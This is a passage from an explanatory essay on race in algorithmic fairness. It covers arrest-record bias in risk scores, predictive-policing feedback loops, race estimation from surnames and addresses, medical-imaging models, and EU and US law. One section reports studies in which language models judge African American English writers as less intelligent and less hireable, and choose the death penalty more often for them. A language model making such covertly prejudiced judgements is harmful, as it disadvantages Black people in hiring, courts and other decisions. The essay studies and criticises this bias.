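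Suppose 40 per cent of the people in each of two groups reoffend. Police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in the first group, whose neighbourhood they patrol heavily, and half of those in the second. The recorded reoffending rates are therefore 30 and 20 per cent. A score calibrated to arrests will give the first group higher risks on average, although its members are no more likely to reoffend.

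The Broward figures don't show that this happened. If both groups had reoffended at the same rate and every arrest had been justified, police would have had to catch Black offenders about 30 per cent more often than white ones to produce the whole gap. They may have, or the groups may have offended at different rates, perhaps because of poverty or unemployment. Arrest records alone can't distinguish these explanations. The distortion is probably smaller for violent crimes, which victims often report, than for drug offences, which police usually have to go looking for.

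The race labels are uncertain too, since nobody at ProPublica knew how the sheriff's office had assigned them. Hanna and colleagues point out that the office treated "Hispanic" as a race. A Hispanic defendant who would have ticked "White" on a census form of the time might therefore appear in neither the Black nor the White column of the COMPAS table. The "Black base rate" that critics and defenders of COMPAS both refer to is the share of defendants labelled Black by the sheriff's office whom police arrested again within two years, so both institutions helped to produce the number.

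In these scores, past arrests count towards a defendant's criminal history, which raises the predicted risk, and later arrests determine whether the prediction counts as correct. If heavy policing inflates both, the score will look accurate when researchers test it against the records. People in jail have little chance to commit the crime that the score predicted, so courts learn whether a prediction was right mainly for the people they release.

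### How patrols create their own evidence

Predictive policing programs use past crime records to decide where to send officers, and the crimes those officers find become new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer and two areas. Suppose a visit to area A finds a crime 10 per cent of the time, a visit to area B finds one 11 per cent of the time, and both areas start with equal records.

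1. The program divides visits in proportion to recorded crime, so each area gets half. Out of 200 visits, the officer finds 10 crimes in A and 11 in B.
2. B now accounts for 52.4 per cent of new records (11 of 21). This is also its true share of the crime, so the program would be right to send it 52.4 per cent of visits and stop there.
3. But when B gets 52.4 per cent of visits, it produces 54.8 per cent of new records, because the officer goes there more often and finds slightly more on each visit.
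4. The program treats the extra records as extra crime and sends more visits to B, which produces still more records.

Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually receives all the visits. If the two areas have identical crime rates, the final split depends on chance and on the program's initial records, so the program never detects that the rates are equal. If a department had always patrolled Black neighbourhoods more heavily, those initial records would already reflect this.

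The shift towards B can take an extremely long time. In this example, if each area starts with 50 recorded crimes, B would need roughly 4,300 before it received 60 per cent of the visits, and more than a trillion before it received 90 per cent. Real programs can shift visits much faster. PredPol, the best known, gives more weight to recent crimes and sends officers to the places with the highest predictions, instead of dividing them in proportion.

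Reports from residents also weaken the loop, because people can call the police from an area that no officer is visiting. According to Ensign and colleagues' formula, if reports and officers' discoveries count equally, area A gets 46.4 per cent of visits, close to the correct 47.6. If reports count for only a tenth, A's share falls to 37.6 per cent, so the danger is greatest for offences that nobody reports.

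Drug crime fits that description, and it was the subject of the best-known test. Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied PredPol's method to drug crime records from Oakland, California, and compared the areas it chose with estimates of where drug users lived, based on public health data. The program repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods. *FairSense* (2025) summarises the result as over-policing in minority neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated patrols in Baltimore. Officers were spread fairly evenly on the first day but were concentrated in fewer places about a year later.

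These are all simulations, so they show what the programs can do with real or realistic records, not what happened to the residents of either city. Ensign and colleagues found that a department can prevent the runaway loop by adjusting the records before the program receives them. In their model, the correction is easiest to see by dividing the crimes an officer finds by the number of visits. Area B then shows 11 crimes per 100 visits however often the officer goes there. This calculation doesn't use race because it measures the patrols, which distorted the records.

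### Dialect as a signal of race

A program can pick up race from the way someone writes. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed language models short texts in this dialect or in standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without ever mentioning race. In one set of tests, the two texts in each pair had the same meaning.

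They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked directly about African Americans, the newer models gave only positive descriptions. When they gave the models text in the dialect instead, the models chose words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and their associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. The models also matched the dialect's speakers with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical murder cases they chose the death penalty more often for defendants who used it. Training with human feedback had improved the models' descriptions of Black people without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

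Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes or no to questions about matched texts. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when a text was in African American English.

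| Question | Average change in percentage points | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

In a separate test, the same 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average. An employer who checked one of these models only by swapping names could conclude that it favoured Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to find. That would explain the contrast, although the study didn't examine how developers trained the models.

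The largest gap in the table, for "professional tone", is the weakest evidence of prejudice, because the phrase partly means following the conventions of office English and a person with no prejudice might also judge the texts differently. That explanation doesn't apply to judgements about intelligence. Törnberg also used only 35 pairs of texts and didn't include another regional dialect, so the experiment can't show how much of the penalty applies to nonstandard English in general. Hofmann and colleagues had checked this with Appalachian English and with texts containing errors, and found that neither explained their results.

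Training may contribute to the problem. Developers often use a *reward model*, a program that grades a language model's draft answers so that the language model learns to produce answers with higher grades. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models matched human preferences less well for texts in African American English and often graded them below equivalent texts in mainstream English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English also makes up only between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters for offensive language remove it too often.

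Attempts to fix the problem have had mixed results. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, trained models to treat matched tweets alike. This reduced average bias when a model was given one tweet at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared two directly. A recruiter using a model to rank applicants would be asking for that kind of comparison.

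Deleting names and racial labels from an application would not change any of this, because the dialect is in the sentences themselves. Removing it would mean rewriting the application in standard English, which changes what the applicant wrote and treats the dialect as the problem to correct.

### Using race to correct a score

Some researchers conclude that a fair score has to take race into account. For example, in the two groups with equal rates of offending, a 40 per cent risk of committing a crime corresponds to a 30 per cent risk of arrest in the heavily policed group and a 20 per cent risk in the other. A court that used one cut-off for everyone would treat equally dangerous people differently. It could treat them alike by setting the cut-off at 30 per cent for the heavily policed group and 20 per cent for the other. Chouldechova suggests that different cut-offs may sometimes be the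 best way to balance error rates.

But the court has to know how often police catch offenders in each group. If it assumes too large a difference, it will release people who are more dangerous than those it detains, and their victims may well belong to the group the correction was meant to help. Race is also a crude proxy for how heavily a person is policed, since a Black defendant from a quiet suburb would get the same correction as one from a heavily patrolled street. Patrol data would be a better measure, if the police kept it.

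In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie propose using race differently, to stop other variables from acting as proxies for it. In one of their methods, the analyst includes race when fitting the equation, then gives everyone the same average value for race when making predictions. For the eight invented workers, half of whom are Black, this method gives the following results.

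| Method | Equation used for predictions | Average prediction, white workers | Average prediction, Black workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use race | 20 − 3 × (Black) + 2 × (years) | $24.00 | $19.00 |
| Delete race | 18.20 + 2.20 × (years) | $22.60 | $20.40 |
| Fit with race, then average it out | 18.50 + 2 × (years) | $22.50 | $20.50 |

Including race in the fit brings the estimated value of a year's education back down to $2, because the estimate no longer includes part of the racial gap. Two workers with the same education get the same prediction, whatever their race. When Yang and Dobbie tested their methods on pretrial data from New York City, they found that using the corrected scores would have meant detaining substantially fewer Black defendants than using common risk scores.

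In the table, the correction narrows the gap between the predictions by only 20 cents. The remaining $2 comes from the difference in education, which the method treats as legitimate even if segregated schools produced it. The method also can't correct for a badly chosen target. If the hospital's software had used it to predict cost, the software would still have underestimated how ill Black patients were. And if every Black worker lives in one postcode and every white worker in another, a regression can't separate the effect of race from that of postcode.

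The case for leaving race out altogether starts from equal treatment. Two defendants with identical records should get the same score, and a defendant can reasonably object to a higher one, or a stricter cut-off, because of a label that a sheriff's clerk chose. Yang and Dobbie's method meets this standard when it makes predictions, but different cut-offs by race do not, and American law may forbid them. A race-blind score is also easier to explain in court. The health study supports this case, since changing what the program predicted removed most of the bias without giving it anyone's race.

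Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, warns that colour-blindness can become a way of avoiding the subject. The argument draws on Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, Zuberi's co-editor on *White Logic, White Methods*, who describes four ways in which people make racial inequality seem acceptable without mentioning race:

- They appeal to equal opportunity in the abstract, ignoring who had opportunities before.
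- They present inequality as natural.
- They blame a group's culture.
- They play down how much discrimination still matters.

A developer who says that different base rates are simply a fact about the population comes close to presenting inequality as natural. Watson-Daniels is persuasive about how researchers should interpret these rates, but that argument doesn't settle whether a program should receive race as an input. A developer can leave race out of the score and still compare the results by race, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital's software.

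## Recording or guessing race to test a system for discrimination

Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the hospital's software underestimated how ill Black patients were because the hospital had recorded its patients' race. Most fairness tests need such a record, but many organisations have none, for reasons Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) give in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*. European privacy law allows the collection of racial data only under strict conditions, and many companies let staff collect only data they have a specific use for. Customers may also be suspicious when asked their race. A company that discovers a racial gap without a plan to close it may be easier to sue, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer that it not look for one.

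A company that wants to run the test anyway can get a race variable in three ways.

| Method | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people | Usually the most accurate, and people know about it | Many don't answer |
| Have staff label people, for example from photographs | Nearly everyone gets a label | Less accurate, and expensive for large groups |
| Estimate race from other data | Cheap, and covers everyone | Most prone to error, and people may never find out |

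A form records self-classification, while a label from a photograph records observed race, so the first two methods can produce different racial gaps.

### What Hanna and colleagues ask of fairness researchers

The paper that did most to bring Zuberi into this field is by Alex Hanna, Emily Denton, Andrew Smart and Jamila Smith-Loud, who were all working at Google. Hanna and colleagues complain that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, with a handful of possible values, and seldom ask where the values came from. They make four recommendations:

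1. Treat race as having several dimensions, choose the one that suits the test, and collect more than one if possible.
2. Explain which categories the study uses, why, and how people ended up in them.
3. Study the processes that produce racial inequality, and not only the differences between racial groups.
4. Start from the experience of the people whom the system harms.

Their example of the third is a survey of predictive policing by Rashida Richardson and colleagues. In nine of the 13 places surveyed, the programs used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise unlawful practices. We can see that these records are a bad basis for predictions without knowing any suspect's race.

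Hanna and colleagues also object to *group fairness*, the family of tests that require some statistic, such as the false positive rate, to be equal across groups. The formulas work the same way if the groups are swapped, so they treat a disadvantage for Black people and one for white people as equivalent. Hanna and colleagues argue that this leaves out the hierarchy that made race worth testing for. They prefer to report a program's results separately for each group, to describe what the program does rather than to set a target for it.

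The objection is right about the formulas, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Someone who calculates two false positive rates can still explain which difference matters more and why. People who believe in equal treatment will also see the symmetry as an advantage. The objection does show that a score can pass such a test and still be unfair, since a score with equal error rates can still send people to jail based on bad police records.

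The paper's first recommendation is to record how people see themselves, how others see them and how dark their skin is. This would make a test more informative, but it would also require holding three sensitive facts about each person instead of one, a drawback the paper does not discuss much.

### How fairness papers choose their categories

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, checked how researchers define race. They read 60 fairness papers that mentioned race, all from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of the field's main conference, and found that 36 gave race some formal definition.

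| How the paper defined race | Papers |
|---|---|
| As an abstract group, for the user to fill in | 12 |
| Black or white | 11 |
| White or non-white | 3 |
| Black or non-Black | 2 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

The last five rows add up to more than 24, the number of papers with specific categories, because some papers used several schemes. The 24 papers used 14 different schemes, none of which matched the census exactly. Only nine papers gave any reason for their choice, and some of the reasons were purely technical, such as an algorithm that could handle only two groups. In one paper outside the 24, the researchers had no sensitive data, so they substituted the first yes-or-no variable in the dataset.

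Only three of the 24 papers explained how they counted people of mixed race. One put them in a "mixed" category, another in "other", and the third left them out.

Abdu and colleagues accept that different studies can have good reasons to use different categories. But a researcher who doesn't have to give reasons can choose the categories that produce the desired answer. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of its white applicants, 70 per cent of its 500 Black applicants and 90 per cent of its 500 Asian applicants. Comparing white with non-white applicants shows no gap, since the approval rate is 80 per cent in both groups, but comparing white with Black applicants shows a gap of 10 percentage points.

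The survey covers one conference in its early years, and one person did the coding. The field has since become more self-critical, so the proportions may have improved.

Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, tried to measure how these choices can affect a program. Mickel trained simple models on the COMPAS records without including anyone's race, and varied which groups' records were used. Overall accuracy stayed between 67.4 and 68.0 per cent. But the false positive rate for Black defendants was 34.8 per cent for a model trained on the records of white and Hispanic defendants, and 41.6 per cent for one trained on the records of Black and Hispanic defendants.

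That is a large difference for anyone wrongly rated high risk. It comes from leaving people out of the training data, not from the names of the categories. An auditor who only relabelled the same defendants would change the reported gap without changing the model. Mickel's results for smaller groups are also fragile. The percentages for defendants labelled "Other" are consistent with a test group of only 69 people, so the difference between the lowest accuracy (62.3 per cent) and the highest (65.2 per cent) amounts to two defendants.

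Mickel proposes that developers fill in a questionnaire about their racial categories, including who decided each person's race and what happens to people who fit two categories. For the COMPAS records, Mickel had to answer "unclear" to both questions. *Racial categories in machine learning* similarly proposes that every racial label in a dataset come with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. Such notes would take little effort and would have prevented much of the confusion about Broward County.

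### Race-like groups from patterns of segregation

Benthall and Haynes also propose a more radical solution, which is to have a program find out which groups a society has separated without telling it anyone's race. They want to avoid two problems. They think a system that ignores race will learn and repeat racial inequality, while one that uses racial categories helps to keep those categories alive, even if its purpose is to reduce inequality. Zuberi faces the same choice about statistics and accepts using racial categories, despite this effect, for as long as society stays stratified.

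The program takes facts that lead people to assign a race, such as skin colour, social class and national origin, and calculates how they differ between neighbourhoods. It uses principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the combination of features on which cases differ most. Here are four invented neighbourhoods of equal size.

| Neighbourhood | Dark skin | Low income | Born abroad |
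|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 10% |

The main difference between these places is skin colour, and income follows it. The procedure therefore gives each resident the score

0.91 × (dark skin) + 0.40 × (low income)

with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Being born abroad gets no weight, because it is unrelated to the main pattern. The designer then picks a cut-off, puts everyone above it in one group, and uses the two groups in an ordinary fairness test. In a city divided by religion or caste, the same procedure could find that division instead, provided the data included it. Benthall and Haynes sketch a second version that uses friendships in place of neighbourhoods.

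They had not built or tested either version when they published the idea. They acknowledge that the groups might not match any race that people recognise, but they think discovering an unrecognised form of segregation would also be useful.

Hanna and colleagues agree about the problem but reject replacing race with a statistical substitute. They argue that this avoids the problem, because race exists as something people believe in and act on. An employer who throws out applications from Black people is responding to race, not to a score for neighbourhood segregation. Groups based on housing may also mean little in a study of courts or schools. People would still interpret the new groups as races, just as customers of genetic testing companies interpret their ancestry results as race despite warnings from geneticists.

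Another problem is that the designer's choice of cut-off determines who belongs to the disadvantaged group. In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 includes everyone with dark skin, while a cut-off of 1 includes only those who are also poor, so a rich Black family belongs under the first but not the second. This turns the political decision about who counts as what into a technical setting, which fewer people will notice. The method also requires data on each person's skin colour, class and origins, and collecting this is more intrusive than asking for their race.

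### Estimating race from a surname and an address

American researchers and companies more often try to estimate the official categories. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, uses it because California does not record voters' race when they register. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) sets out the calculation:

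p(race | surname, place) ∝ p(race | surname) × p(place | race)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to each race, which the Census Bureau publishes for common surnames. The second is the share of all people of that race who live in that place, which comes from census counts.

In an invented example, 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are white and 40 per cent are Black. One person with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in every 1,000 of the state's white residents and 6 in every 1,000 of its Black residents.

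1. For white, multiply 0.6 by 0.001 to get 0.0006.
2. For Black, multiply 0.4 by 0.006 to get 0.0024.
3. Divide each result by their sum, 0.0030, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This person is 20 per cent likely to be white and 80 per cent likely to be Black.

If the same person moved to a neighbourhood that is home to 4 of every 1,000 white residents and 1 of every 1,000 Black residents, the estimated probability that they are Black would fall to 14 per cent. An address helps predict race only because Americans live in segregated places. The method therefore works worst for people who live mostly among people of another race, such as a Black family in a white suburb.

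The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and place are unrelated. This fails when, for example, recent Nigerian immigrants settle in the same few neighbourhoods. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) reduces the problem by adding voter registration lists, which show where particular surnames are common. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census often undercounts minorities, and its surname files leave out many of their surnames for being too rare. LinkedIn's *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) says the method reportedly does worse for younger people, possibly because it relied on the 2010 census. The method also cannot distinguish Hmong from Japanese Americans, because it returns only the census's broad groups.

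### What the errors do to a racial gap

Errors about individuals' race usually don't cancel out, even over thousands of people. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, explain that the errors are often related to the outcome under study, which generally makes racial gaps look smaller than they are.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from one neighbourhood. Half come from people with surname P, of whom 80 per cent are Black, and half from people with surname Q, of whom 20 per cent are Black. The rest are white. The lender approves 60 per cent of Black applicants and 80 per cent of white applicants, whatever their surname.

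| Surname | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | All applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 240 of 400 | 80 of 100 | 320 of 500 (64%) |
| Q | 60 of 100 | 320 of 400 | 380 of 500 (76%) |

The true gap is 20 points, but an auditor without a race variable sees only the last column. Labelling every P as Black and every Q as white gives a gap of 12 points. A common alternative counts each P as 80 per cent of a Black applicant and 20 per cent of a white one, and each Q the other way round. In this example, it gives approval rates of 66.4 and 73.6 per cent, a gap of only 7.2 points, although it seems the more careful method.

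Weighting by probability gives the right answer if the lender's decisions depend only on surnames and addresses. It can give the wrong answer when the lender treats Black and white people with the same surname and neighbourhood differently, which is what an auditor most wants to detect. A company that finds a small gap with this method therefore has only weak evidence that it isn't discriminating.

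Labels can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose instead that a lender approves 60 per cent of applicants from a neighbourhood that is 80 per cent Black, and 80 per cent of applicants from an equally large one that is 20 per cent Black, regardless of race within each neighbourhood. The true racial gap is 12 points, but an auditor who labels everyone by the majority race of their neighbourhood will report a gap of 20 points.

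McCartan and colleagues correct the weighting error by using the differences between surnames. In the example with surnames P and Q, let b and w be the unknown approval rates for Black and white applicants. The table's last column then gives two equations:

0.8b + 0.2w = 64

0.2b + 0.8w = 76

Their solution is b = 60 and w = 80, which recovers the full gap. The researchers' actual method handles many surnames, places and other characteristics at once. They tested it on voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records race, and it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84 per cent.

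The correction itself assumes that a surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, address and the other recorded characteristics are known. That is plausible for party registration, but less plausible for a lender who reads the names, since a Black applicant called Yoder may be taken for white and treated better than one called Washington. The method is therefore least reliable when discrimination works through names, as it did in the hiring experiments.

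### Faces and X-rays

Race estimates from photographs depend on who labelled the program's training photographs. Mickel cites Khan and Fu, who found that face datasets with similar racial categories sorted people into them inconsistently, even when the datasets came from similar cultural settings. Another study Mickel cites found that image models labelled people of mixed race as members of a minority group more often than as members of the majority. Nobody programmed the models to follow the one-drop rule, but their labelling resembled it.

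For some tests, appearance is the right thing to measure. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They sorted the faces by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology, because they considered racial labels too unstable. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. A camera responds to skin and light, so skin type suits this test better than a census category. It would suit a study of wages less well, because employers also react to names and accents. Hanna and colleagues praise this approach but warn researchers not to equate race with skin colour, or to let measuring faces lead to the old pseudoscience of reading character from them.

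In 2022 the radiologist Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained programs to predict patients' self-reported race from their medical scans alone. Doctors cannot see race in X-rays, but the programs scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Factors that might explain this, such as differences in body weight or disease, predicted race far less well.

The programs learned to match a social label. Anything that differs on average between people with different labels could help them do so, including ancestry, living conditions and hospital equipment, so their success doesn't prove that race is biological. In 2024 William Lotter found that part of the signal came from how technicians took and processed the X-rays. Adjusting for this reduced a known bias in which programs had missed disease more often in some groups.

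A 2024 study by Yuzhe Yang, Gichoya and colleagues suggests that the ability does matter for patients. The programs that encoded the most information about race, age and sex tended to have the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy. The researchers could narrow the gaps at the hospital whose data they had used, but the improvement often disappeared on scans from elsewhere. A hospital can therefore delete race from its records and still have software that responds to race, and it will need its own race data to check whether this is happening.

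### European law

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to infer a person's race. The ban exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Developers can sort faces by skin type to check a program's errors, but a bank cannot use software that guesses each applicant's race from a photograph. The ban does not cover BISG, which uses surnames and addresses rather than biometric data, although general privacy law still restricts it.

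The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* allows the use of racial data to detect and correct bias. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended it to organisations that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI. According to the regulation's preamble, bias can also arise in these cases, for example when a public authority scores permit applications. The change took effect on 27 July 2026 (IAPP, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). The National Law Review reports that Europe's data protection authorities asked for the change to stay narrow in scope when it was still a proposal.

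Anyone who relies on Article 4a has to meet six conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the racial data and keep it secure, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the storage period ends if that comes first.
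- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions address many of the usual fears about racial records, but two of them may make it harder to hold an organisation accountable. If no other party is allowed to see the data, an independent auditor will struggle to check the organisation's conclusions. If the organisation deletes the data after correcting a formula, it may be unable to find the people the old formula harmed. The American transplant network had to find such people.

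The article also creates no duty to test. An organisation that would rather not know whether its software discriminates can leave the permission unused.

### American law

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, but requires them to ask for home loans. A lender that wants to check its car loans or credit cards for discrimination therefore usually has to estimate race. Andrus and Villeneuve note that in many fields the law forbids only asking about race, not estimating it to look for discrimination. Lenders will also have to report data on small-business loans under a law that calls for the owners' race, with a compliance date of 1 January 2028, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*.

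The reason for running such tests has weakened since 2025. American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of race, while *disparate impact* means using a rule that disadvantages one racial group without sufficient justification, even unintentionally. A score that leaves out race will usually raise the problem of disparate impact, which is normally found by comparing results statistically by race.

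In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending, then removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 21 July 2026, and that the Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision. The Bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

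Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to keep testing for discrimination, because disparate-impact liability remained in force under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws when the Bureau finalised its rule. It is also unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

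Defenders of the change can argue that the threat of liability for any statistical gap pushes companies towards quotas, and that a lender who treats identical applicants the same has done nothing wrong. But direct evidence of intent is hard to find in software such as the hospital's, which never received anyone's race.

### Whether a company may use race to correct a score

A company that finds a gap has to decide how to close it, and a correction that uses race may itself count as discrimination. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the law professor Pauline Kim argues that this risk is exaggerated. She distinguishes taking race into account while designing a program from treating individuals differently because of their race. If a developer notices that a score is biased and removes the cause, the same improved rule applies to people of every race. Kim considers this ordinary compliance with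 anti-discrimination law, which needs no special justification as affirmative action.

The corrections discussed earlier fall at different points on Kim's scale.

| Correction | How it uses race | Legal risk on Kim's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Predict illness instead of cost | Only to discover the error | Low, since everyone gets the same rule |
| Fit the equation with race, then average race out | To estimate the other coefficients | Moderate, since two people with the same record still get the same score |
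| Set a different cut-off for each race | To decide individual cases | High, since two people with the same score can get different decisions |

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race or using different cut-offs for different races.

Kim wrote before the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard in 2023. The CFPB cited that ruling when it restricted lending programmes aimed at particular racial groups. The ruling makes Kim's distinction more important, because a correction that counts as affirmative action is now much harder to defend. The distinction still holds, since Harvard had considered the race of individual applicants. But judges haven't yet settled whether a method like Yang and Dobbie's counts as affirmative action, so a cautious company will prefer to change what its program predicts.

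### Weighing collection against its risks

Andrus and Villeneuve do not oppose collecting racial data, but they think fairness researchers underestimate its dangers. A leak can expose individuals to discrimination, and an organisation can use their data for a purpose they never agreed to. In 2019, for example, the US government developed a tool called PATTERN to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020 officials began using it to help decide which prisoners could move to home confinement during the pandemic, although its data was never meant for that purpose.

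Other risks affect whole communities. Governments and companies already watch poor and minority neighbourhoods more closely than others, often in the name of improving services, and a fairness test can become one more reason to do so. People may respond by hiding information. After users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer disclosed it. Andrus and Villeneuve also worry that the organisation holding the data will get to define what counts as unfair.

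Estimating race avoids the awkwardness of asking people about it, but these dangers remain. Facebook once let advertisers choose audiences by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages people visited. According to Benthall and Haynes, the company insisted that this was not race because users had never stated their race. Advertisers could still use the feature to illegally keep Black, Asian and Hispanic people from seeing housing advertisements. People who are asked their race can at least refuse to answer, and if they do answer, they know that the company has the information.

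Most of these objections are to permanent records of everyone's race, which a fairness test rarely needs. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of white applicants and 75 per cent of Black applicants. By the usual standards, an auditor would need to know the race of about 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A lender with a million customers could ask a few thousand volunteers for their race, give the answers to a team that plays no part in lending, and delete the answers after the test. Comparing the answers with the lender's estimates of race from surnames would also show how reliable those estimates are.

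In a voluntary sample, the people most afraid of discrimination may be the least willing to answer. If the lender has treated them worse than others, the sample will understate the gap. Andrus and Villeneuve recommend involving the affected groups in deciding what to collect and why, which might persuade more of them to take part. They also point out that interviews and other small studies can reveal unfair treatment without a large dataset.

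A sample is no use to an organisation that has to compensate people individually, as the transplant network did. An organisation that has used race to make decisions about people therefore has a duty to keep its record of their race for as long as they might be owed a correction. If an organisation has never used race, it can usually begin with a sample.
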